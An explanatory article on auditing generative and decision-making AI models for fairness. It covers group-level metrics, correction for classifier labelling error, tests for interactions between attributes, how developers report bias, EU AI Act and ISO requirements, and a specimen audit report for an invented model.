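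Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers and researchers publish a Fairness Card with every claim about a generative model's fairness. The card identifies the system, its intended use, the harms and groups covered, the prompts and sampling settings, the scoring method, any attempts to reduce bias and the plan for monitoring the model after release. It also states whether the results describe a bare model or a finished product, whose hidden instructions and safety filters can change its behavior. The completed *Fairness Card* (2026) for the Qwen audit prints all 20 prompt wordings and flags the model if any group's rate exceeds 5% in any prompt family, a limit that Qwen exceeds.

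The card makes it harder to choose a flattering prompt family without readers noticing, but it can't stop a developer from trying many and publishing one. The rule also tends to overstate the worst true rate, because taking the worst of four groups in four families means picking the highest of 16 noisy rates (the winner's curse). Adding more families can only raise the result.

A second test by the same researchers shows how many details a card may need to cover. They told a model from Mistral that Philippe and Elena were a top manager and an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. In one version, the prompt added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked traveling. At a low temperature, the model picked Elena as the manager in 50% of its answers and Philippe in 26%. At a higher temperature, Elena's lead disappeared, and the figures were 26% and 28%. Criteo AI Lab describes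 this as the verdict flipping, but each condition had only 50 answers, so Philippe led by a single answer. In several conditions, swapping the order of the names was also enough to change which person the model usually picked, so an auditor should use both orders equally often.

### Balanced outputs of unequal quality

Many methods for making generators fairer aim only to generate each group in the right proportion. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that this doesn't ensure equal quality across groups. They measure quality by a divergence, a number that is zero when the model's outputs have the same distribution as real data and grows as the two differ. In one of their examples, a model generates two groups in exactly the right proportions, half each, and has an overall divergence of 1. The two groups could be similar in quality, or one could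 have a divergence of 0.02 and the other 1.98.

They therefore propose a separate requirement, equalized generative treatment. If $P_a$ is the real distribution for group $a$ and $Q_a$ is the model's, then for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$

$$\big|D(P_a \,\|\, Q_a) - D(P_b \,\|\, Q_b)\big| \le \delta$$

where $D$ is the divergence and $\delta$ is the largest difference the auditor will accept. This is a limit on a gap, so a model that generates every group equally badly meets it.

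Vérine and colleagues tested image models on photographs of faces and language models on Wikipedia biographies, comparing men with women. They discarded surplus outputs until the proportions were right, then measured precision (the share of outputs that resemble real examples) and recall (the share of real examples that resemble something the model generates). A model with high precision and low recall produces convincing outputs with little variety.

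| | Largest gap in precision | Largest gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 3.2 points | 7.7 points |
| Biographies | 25.4 points | 15.1 points |

They report that precision was usually higher for women and recall for men. The results for faces fit this pattern, because the two gaps partly cancel when precision and recall are added. The results for biographies don't fit it, because the gap in the sum for the larger Llama 3.2 model is 40.4 points. This equals the two separate gaps added together, so one group must have done worse on both measures.

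To narrow these gaps, the researchers trained the models on whichever group currently had the higher loss, much as Sagawa and colleagues did with the waterbirds. For one face model, the gap in recall fell from 4.2 points to 0.2, but recall for the better-served group also fell, from 91.7% to 86.6%. The gaps imply that the other group's recall fell too, from 87.5% to between 86.4% and 86.8%. Since neither group gained, this was levelling down on recall, although Vérine and colleagues describe the change as a redistribution of errors between groups. For the biographies, the same training only reduced the largest gap in precision from 25.4 points to 22.3.

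Their theory explains why requiring equal quality across groups can make a model worse overall. If a model gets the group proportions right and must have nearly the same divergence for every group, its overall divergence can't be much lower than the lowest divergence this type of model can achieve for the hardest group.

### When a classifier labels the outputs

Checking thousands of generated faces by hand is slow, so auditors often use a classifier to label them, and its mistakes distort the measured proportions. Let $\pi$ be the true share of women among the outputs, $s_w$ the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly and $s_m$ the probability that it labels a man correctly. The share it labels as women is, on average,

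$$q = \pi s_w + (1-\pi)(1-s_m)$$

Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of CEOs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both sexes. The auditor will measure 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14% women, which makes the generator look more balanced than it is. Errors can also make a balanced generator look unbalanced. If half the people in the pictures are women, and the classifier is right about 85% of women and 98% of men, the auditor will measure 43.5% women.

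An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\pi = \frac{q-(1-s_m)}{s_w+s_m-1}$$

In the CEO example, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%. In 2023, Christopher Teo and two colleagues developed a correction based on the classifier's error rates, called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). Teo (2024) summarized that work in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Modelling (NeurIPS 2023)*. Correcting the estimate makes it noisier, because the auditor also divides the sampling error by $s_w+s_m-1$. The correction also relies on error rates that may come from real photographs, and the classifier may do worse on generated ones.

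Labeling errors affect quality comparisons too, especially for small groups. In the CEO example, about 68% of the pictures labeled as women actually show women. The rest show men, so a true quality gap of 12 points between the sexes would appear as about 8, if the mislabeled pictures are typical in quality for the sex they actually show.

The model or person judging an output's content can also be wrong, and a simple check is to repeat the scoring with a different judge. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to score bias in ten models' text continuations and tested whether adding a second attribute, such as race, raised or lowered the score. Human judges agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed in 32. This agreement reasonably supports the overall pattern, but the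 result of any single comparison could depend on the judge.

### Combinations whose effects only add up

Many audits of combined attributes report a subgroup when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone would predict. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) shows that this criterion is often met when the attributes' separate effects just add up. Suppose a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If these effects add up, the model will rate a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, which puts her $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}$, or 5 points, from the Hindu man. She is further from him than the Hindu woman or the Muslim man is, although the combination has no effect of its own.

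An interaction is a departure from that sum. If $\bar y$ is the average answer, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the separate effects of two attribute values, and $\bar y_{ab}$ is the average answer for people with both, then the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ab} = \bar y_{ab} - (\bar y + u_a + u_b)$$

If two effects of equal size add together, their combination is further from the average than either effect alone whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. Unrelated effects on many measurements tend to be close to 90 degrees apart, so their combination will often meet the usual criterion even when the effects don't interact.

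The usual significance tests don't solve this. They compare the real data with data in which someone has shuffled the identities among the people, which removes every effect of identity. A significant result therefore shows that identity matters, but not that the attributes interact. Rahul and colleagues replace both the criterion and the test:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each person's answers as a sum of separate effects, one for each attribute.
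2. For each pair of attribute values, measure how far the average answer is from the prediction.
3. Create 2,000 datasets with no interactions by keeping the predictions and randomly flipping the sign of what the regression left unexplained for each person.
4. Flag a pair only if its distance, adjusted for the size of the subgroup, exceeds the largest one in 95% of those datasets.

To compare the methods, they built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the separate effects and removing the interactions. They then added interactions of a known size to see how many each method would find.

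| Criterion | Comparison data | False alarms per dataset | Added interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Worse than each attribute alone | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Far from the sum | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The paper's main comparison is 66.1 false alarms against 0.09 and a recovery rate of 32% against 84%, but the 66.1 and the 32% come from different versions of the usual criterion. With better comparison data, the usual criterion no longer raises false alarms, but it misses two-thirds of the interactions. Most of those it misses push the answers in a new direction rather than further in the same one.

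The new method raised at least one false alarm in 8.7% of the datasets, against a target of 5%. The share rose to 20% when the researchers rounded the answers to a questionnaire's four or five options. Rounding creates small interactions because the effects no longer add up exactly. Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. If a model refuses 2% of requests about a reference group, 4% about women and 6% about Muslims, the predicted rate for Muslim women is 8% if the effects add and 12% if they multiply. A measured rate of 12% is therefore an interaction on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative one.

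### Ten thousand Indian personas

Rahul and colleagues then used the method to audit 13 open models. They generated 10,000 descriptions of Indian people, combining gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste, and placed each person in one of 50 everyday scenes. The models rated every person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. Asking about 10,000 people, instead of drawing many answers about a few, avoids outputs that repeat each other, although descriptions that share a scene may still be similar.

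On average, the usual criterion flagged 52 of the 738 pairs of attribute values with at least 50 people per model (7.1%), and the new method flagged 22 (3.0%). Both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The researchers confirmed this by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions. The same technique revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the main test couldn't have found because those subgroups were too small. Rewording the prompts didn't change where the interactions occurred but could change their direction.

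The audit measures the traits that models attribute to people, not harm to those people. A model that rates someone as more anxious hasn't necessarily treated that person worse, and a higher rating for empathy may be a stereotype too. The researchers also assigned the attributes independently, except for keeping caste and religion compatible, so the results don't show how often Indian users would encounter these effects.

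The 66 false alarms are false only as claims about interactions. If a hiring model penalizes women and Muslims separately and the penalties add up, Muslim women are still worse off than Muslim men or Hindu women. An auditor looking for the worst-off subgroup should report Muslim women whether or not their disadvantage equals the sum of the two penalties. The test for interactions then shows whether a developer could help them by fixing two separate biases or has to deal with the combination itself. By contrast, in the hiring tool with 400 applicants, race and sex had no separate effects and the whole disparity was an interaction, which is known as fairness gerrymandering.

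### Two other audits of combined attributes

Boufaied and colleagues tested six models, all released by 2025, on questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each question describes two people and asks, for example, which of them was trying to buy drugs. In some versions the text gives the answer, and in others it doesn't, so the right choice is "unknown". The researchers measured how often the models gave the favorable answer about people of each combination of race and sex, and of race and social class.

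The audit used two summary measures, which often disagreed. The first, introduced by Kearns and colleagues, was the deviation from the overall rate, weighted by group size. It was at most 0.03 for every model. The second was based on the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroup rates. When the text gave the answer, Llama 3 scored 0.02 on the first measure for race and sex, even though one subgroup received favorable answers about 11 times as often as another. For the other five models, the ratio was infinite because at least one subgroup never received a favorable answer. Low values on the first measure are therefore weak evidence of fairness, because weighting by size hides large deviations in small subgroups.

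The high ratios may not show bias either, because the calculation ignores which answer was correct. If a Black man in the text was lost and a white woman was buying drugs, the correct answer is the unfavorable one about the woman. A model that answered every question correctly could therefore have an infinite ratio if the questions weren't balanced across subgroups. Calculating both measures for all-correct answers would give a baseline.

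One of the paper's main findings also looks doubtful. The paper reports that five of the six models were more accurate on questions about race and sex when the right answer went against a stereotype. But for all six models, the published accuracy on those questions is identical to a separate bias score, which suggests a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's result on an existing test changes when the prompt mentions one more attribute. They produced 479,066 variants of test questions, for example by changing "a woman" to "an Asian woman". In a task where models had to recognize biased text, adding "white" to items about gender lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) from 0.47 to 0.35, while adding "Black" raised it to 0.64. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original items and on those with "white", but adding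 "Black" reversed the ranking by a small margin.

Averages concealed many of these changes. When the researchers added "Black", GPT-5-mini failed 17% of the items it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 52% of those it had previously failed. To check whether any extra word would have a similar effect, they added "standing" in a different task, where models choose the least biased of several options. Averaged over five models, the F1 score fell by 0.01 with "standing" and rose by 0.02 with "white" and 0.10 with "Black". The effect of "Black" is therefore unlikely to come from the longer wording alone, though adding "Black" hardly affected two of the five models. Like Rahul and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't estimate real-world harm. They also have no additive prediction, so their audit shows that a second attribute matters but not whether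 it interacts with the first.

### What developers' system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card or technical report with a new model. Vladimirova and colleagues reviewed how several from 2024 and 2025 treat bias. The reports on Mixtral and GPT-5 include results from BBQ, the card for Gemini 3 Pro concentrates on safety and review processes, and the report on DeepSeek 3 has little or no discussion of bias. The reviewers conclude that developers mention bias more often than before but rarely give enough detail to compare the results.

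In July 2026, Anthropic stated in the opening summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in several areas, including "bias and integrity". This statement compares the two models without giving results for any group. The rest of the card may include a breakdown by group, but neither the summary nor the reviewers' descriptions of the earlier reports mention a worst-group result.

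A BBQ score can't replace one, because it is an average over groups. For questions whose text gives the answer, the standard score is

$$s = 2\times\frac{\text{answers that match the stereotype}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means that half of those answers match a stereotype. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers about one group match the stereotype, and 20 of 100 about another. The groups' scores are 0.6 and −0.6, but the combined score is 0.

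For questions where "unknown" is correct, the score is $s$ multiplied by the share of questions the model got wrong. Most of the models Boufaied and colleagues tested correctly answered at least 99% of such questions about race and sex. At 99% accuracy, the score can't exceed 0.01, even if every wrong answer matches a stereotype about the same group.

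## Writing the audit report and judging someone else's

Readers can't recover each group's results from a combined BBQ score. Model P's audit is easier to check, because they can use the number of people tested and the number of errors in each group to recalculate the weighted mean, the worst-group value, the gap and the standard errors. A report that includes those counts is useful even to readers who would have chosen a different headline metric.

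### What to put in the report

The report has to state what the auditor decided before seeing any results, because readers can't work this out from the counts: the groups, the base metric, the headline summary measure, the highest acceptable error rate and the type of interval. Models P, Q and R each come first on at least one summary measure, so an auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make any of them look best. On intervals, Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) offer four ways to calculate a margin of error for several demographic groups at once in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*. They advise testers to pick one in advance, because trying more than one undermines the stated confidence level.

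The plan should also state and explain the sample size for each group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) addresses a shortage of advice on how much data auditors need, especially when groups differ in size.

The results should start with the worst-group value and the weighted mean side by side, followed by the full table of groups. They should also include the candidate set, the null baseline and a corrected interval for the worst-group value.

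The auditor should list every excluded group with its size, its result and the reason for excluding it, as New York City requires for small categories in hiring audits. The report should also give the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar's disclosure standard also includes how often the worst-off group changes when someone reruns the audit. For a generative model, a Fairness Card covers the prompts and sampling settings.

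### Who has to prove what

Suppose a regulator decides that no group should have an error rate above 10%. It can require proof of harm, failing a model only if the whole interval for some group's error rate is above 10%. Or it can require proof of adequacy, passing a model only if the whole interval for every group's error rate is at or below 10%.

Group F's corrected interval under Model P is 7.9% to 28.1%. Because the interval includes 10%, the audit has proved neither harm nor adequacy. The model therefore stays in use under the first rule but not under the second.

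With 100 people in F, the interval is entirely above the 10% limit only if the model makes at least 21 errors, and entirely below it only if the model makes four or fewer. A model with a true error rate of 18% in F would make 21 or more errors in about a quarter of audits. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the limit, would make four or fewer in about 44% of audits. Small samples therefore favour the developer if the audit requires proof of harm, and the people in the group if it requires proof of adequacy.

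The two rules also give developers different incentives. Under the harm rule, a developer gains by testing fewer people. If the audit had included only 20 people from F, the model would have failed only with eight or more errors (40%). The adequacy rule rewards collecting more data, but no model can pass it for a very small group. Even zero errors among 28 people isn't quite enough at the usual 5% level, because a model with a true error rate of 10% would get that result 5.2% of the time. A developer might respond by refusing to serve such a small group.

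Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend three outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information. They borrow the adequacy rule from drug regulation, where statisticians developed it to show that two drugs are equivalent. Showing equivalence takes more than failing to find a difference. Model P's result is "insufficient information". This result helps the people in F only if the regulator has said in advance what will happen next, such as human review of the model's decisions and a deadline for more testing.

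The verdict on F also depends on the type of interval. The ordinary, zoom-corrected and Bonferroni-corrected Wilson intervals all start just above 10%, so any of them would prove harm. The hybrid interval starts at 6.6% and would not. An exact one-sided test corrected for six groups would also narrowly fail to prove harm, because a group with a true rate of 10% would have 18 or more errors in 1.0% of samples, and the test's threshold is 0.8%. When a result is this close, the auditor should keep to the planned interval and tell readers that another would have changed the verdict.

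### Limits, equality and access to data

A limit separates a difference that exists from one that is large enough to matter. Huang and Hooker tested quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers to see whether legitimate rating factors were acting as stand-ins for race. The usual formula for the standard error flagged none of the insurers. A corrected formula, designed for software that always quotes the same price for the same customer profile, gave a statistically significant result for all 34, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial effect. (The data described zip codes, with estimates of race, so they illustrate the method and don't settle the case against any insurer.)

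Some auditors set no limit and test for equality instead. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) classifies a product as inequitable if one group's false negative rate falls outside the range that chance would produce if all groups had the same rate. This harm rule is easier to pass with less data. In one set of simulations by Schuckers and colleagues, with six groups and an overall false negative rate of 2.5%, the margin around the overall rate was about 3.5 points with 400 people and 1.8 points with 1,200. A group with a rate of 5.5%, more than twice the overall rate, would count as fairly treated in the smaller test but not in the larger one.

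*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* recommends different tests for certifying a violation and for early screening. Certification requires the lower limit of the disparity to exceed the tolerance, which protects developers from false accusations. A regulator about to impose a fine needs this kind of test. The screening tests produce more false alarms near the tolerance but miss fewer real problems, which is what a hospital needs when monitoring its own software.

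Limited access to data is another reason to require proof of adequacy for high-stakes systems. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated outside audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that common privacy protections, such as sharing less data or anonymising it, could make estimates from individual records much less accurate. The organisation that controls the data benefits from that inaccuracy when the rule requires proof of harm, but has a reason to provide better data when the rule requires proof of adequacy.

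### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes many hiring and credit-scoring tools as high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used. They must also describe its performance for specific people or groups, but only "when appropriate".

Developers must also prepare more detailed technical documentation for the authorities. The required contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page include accuracy for specific groups, expected overall accuracy, metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Developers must also explain why the performance metrics suit the system.

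None of these provisions specifies a summary measure, a minimum sample size, a confidence interval or a minimum accuracy for any group. The developer of Model P could report 94.4% accuracy overall and 82% for F without mentioning that the second figure comes from 100 people. Some of these requirements may come later. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

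The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Smaller companies may submit a simplified version of the technical documentation.

The amended Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not let other parties access the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Read literally, these rules would keep the individual records from an outside auditor. The group counts in the report may then be the only evidence anyone else can check.

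### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), gives biometric testers more detailed instructions. It requires a written plan before the test. The plan must name the groups, the performance measures, the method for comparing groups and the size of difference that matters. It must also give the target sample size and the target probabilities of finding a difference that doesn't exist and of missing one that does. The standard only recommends that the plan describe the expected uncertainty and the statistical tests, but it has a separate section on calculating uncertainty.

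The standard therefore covers sampling error, which the AI Act does not. For more than two groups, it also describes two summary measures, the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. Both are relative, so a buyer needs the group rates as well. But *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* points out that the standard doesn't prescribe a single fairness score, so testers still have a choice.

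The standard leaves it to regulators and buyers to define an acceptable difference between groups. It excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so it wouldn't apply to the classifiers in Gender Shades.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, covers biometric tests in general. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) summarises its reporting rules, under which testers should state the decision threshold, the statistical uncertainty, and the numbers of people and comparisons. The paper finds a gap between these recommendations and common practice.

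### A specimen report on Model P

A short report on the invented Model P could read as follows.

> The auditor tested Model P on a random sample of 10,000 people from the population it serves, counting a decision as an error if it differed from the correct one. Before the test, the auditor chose the worst-group error rate as the headline metric, set a limit of 10% for every group, and decided to use 95% intervals with a Bonferroni correction for six groups. Group F had the highest error rate, at 18% (interval 7.9% to 28.1%). The overall error rate was 5.6%.

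| Group | People | Errors | Error rate | Corrected interval | Compared with the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 160 | 4% | 3.2% to 4.8% | within it |
| B | 3,600 | 180 | 5% | 4.0% to 6.0% | within it |
| C | 1,200 | 96 | 8% | 5.9% to 10.1% | unresolved |
| D | 900 | 81 | 9% | 6.5% to 11.5% | unresolved |
| E | 200 | 26 | 13% | 6.7% to 19.3% | unresolved |
| F | 100 | 18 | 18% | 7.9% to 28.1% | unresolved |

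> The group with the highest true error rate could be D, E or F. If all groups had the same true error rate, the highest of the six results would average about 7%, and a result of 18% or more would occur about once in 90,000 audits. The auditor excluded no groups, and the group of every person tested is known. The result is "insufficient information" because the audit doesn't prove that any group's error rate is above 10%, or that every group's rate is within that limit. The developer will test 180 more people from F within three months. Until then, staff will review the model's decisions about people in groups C to F.

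If F's true error rate is 18%, the new sample has about an 80% chance of showing harm. The original audit would have needed about 280 people from F for the same chance, because its interval had to be widened to account for testing six groups. The new test covers only F, so it doesn't need that correction as long as the auditor analyses the new sample separately from the original one.

It will be harder to show whether group D meets the limit because its rate is close to it. If D's true rate is 9%, the auditor would need about 6,400 people for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%. More testing may not be worth the cost, and the regulator may have to decide what to do about D without a clear answer.

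Group C misses the limit by only a tenth of a point, because its interval is widened to account for testing six groups. An auditor who wanted a single verdict on the whole model could drop that adjustment when deciding whether the model passes. If some group's true rate is above 10%, the model can pass only if that group's test is wrong, and testing each group at the 5% level limits that risk to 5%. Without the adjustment, C's upper limit would be 9.3%, but D's would be 10.6%, so Model P still wouldn't pass.

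### Signs that a published audit misleads

- The report gives the worst group's rate but not its size. Two errors among 11 people make 18%, and so do 1,800 among 10,000.
- It gives a gap, a ratio or a Gini coefficient without the group rates. In one test of face verification in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Qwen2-VL-2B had a lower Gini coefficient across ethnic groups than FaceLLM-8B (0.059 against 0.092). But its error rate was 34%, against 5%, when each model's threshold made false matches and misses equally common.
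- Small groups are missing, or the auditor has merged them, which can hide the worst result. Readers can sometimes find missing people by adding up the groups and comparing the sum with the total.
- The auditor reports "no significant difference" but not the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
- The interval for the worst group is the ordinary one, even though the auditor picked the group after seeing the results.
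- The overall rate comes from a sample that doesn't resemble the people the system serves, and the auditor hasn't reweighted it.
- The headline measure has changed since the last audit, and the new report doesn't give the old one.
- The organisation under audit chose the data, and the report doesn't explain how. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can claim to be transparent while handing over data too poor to reveal a disparity.
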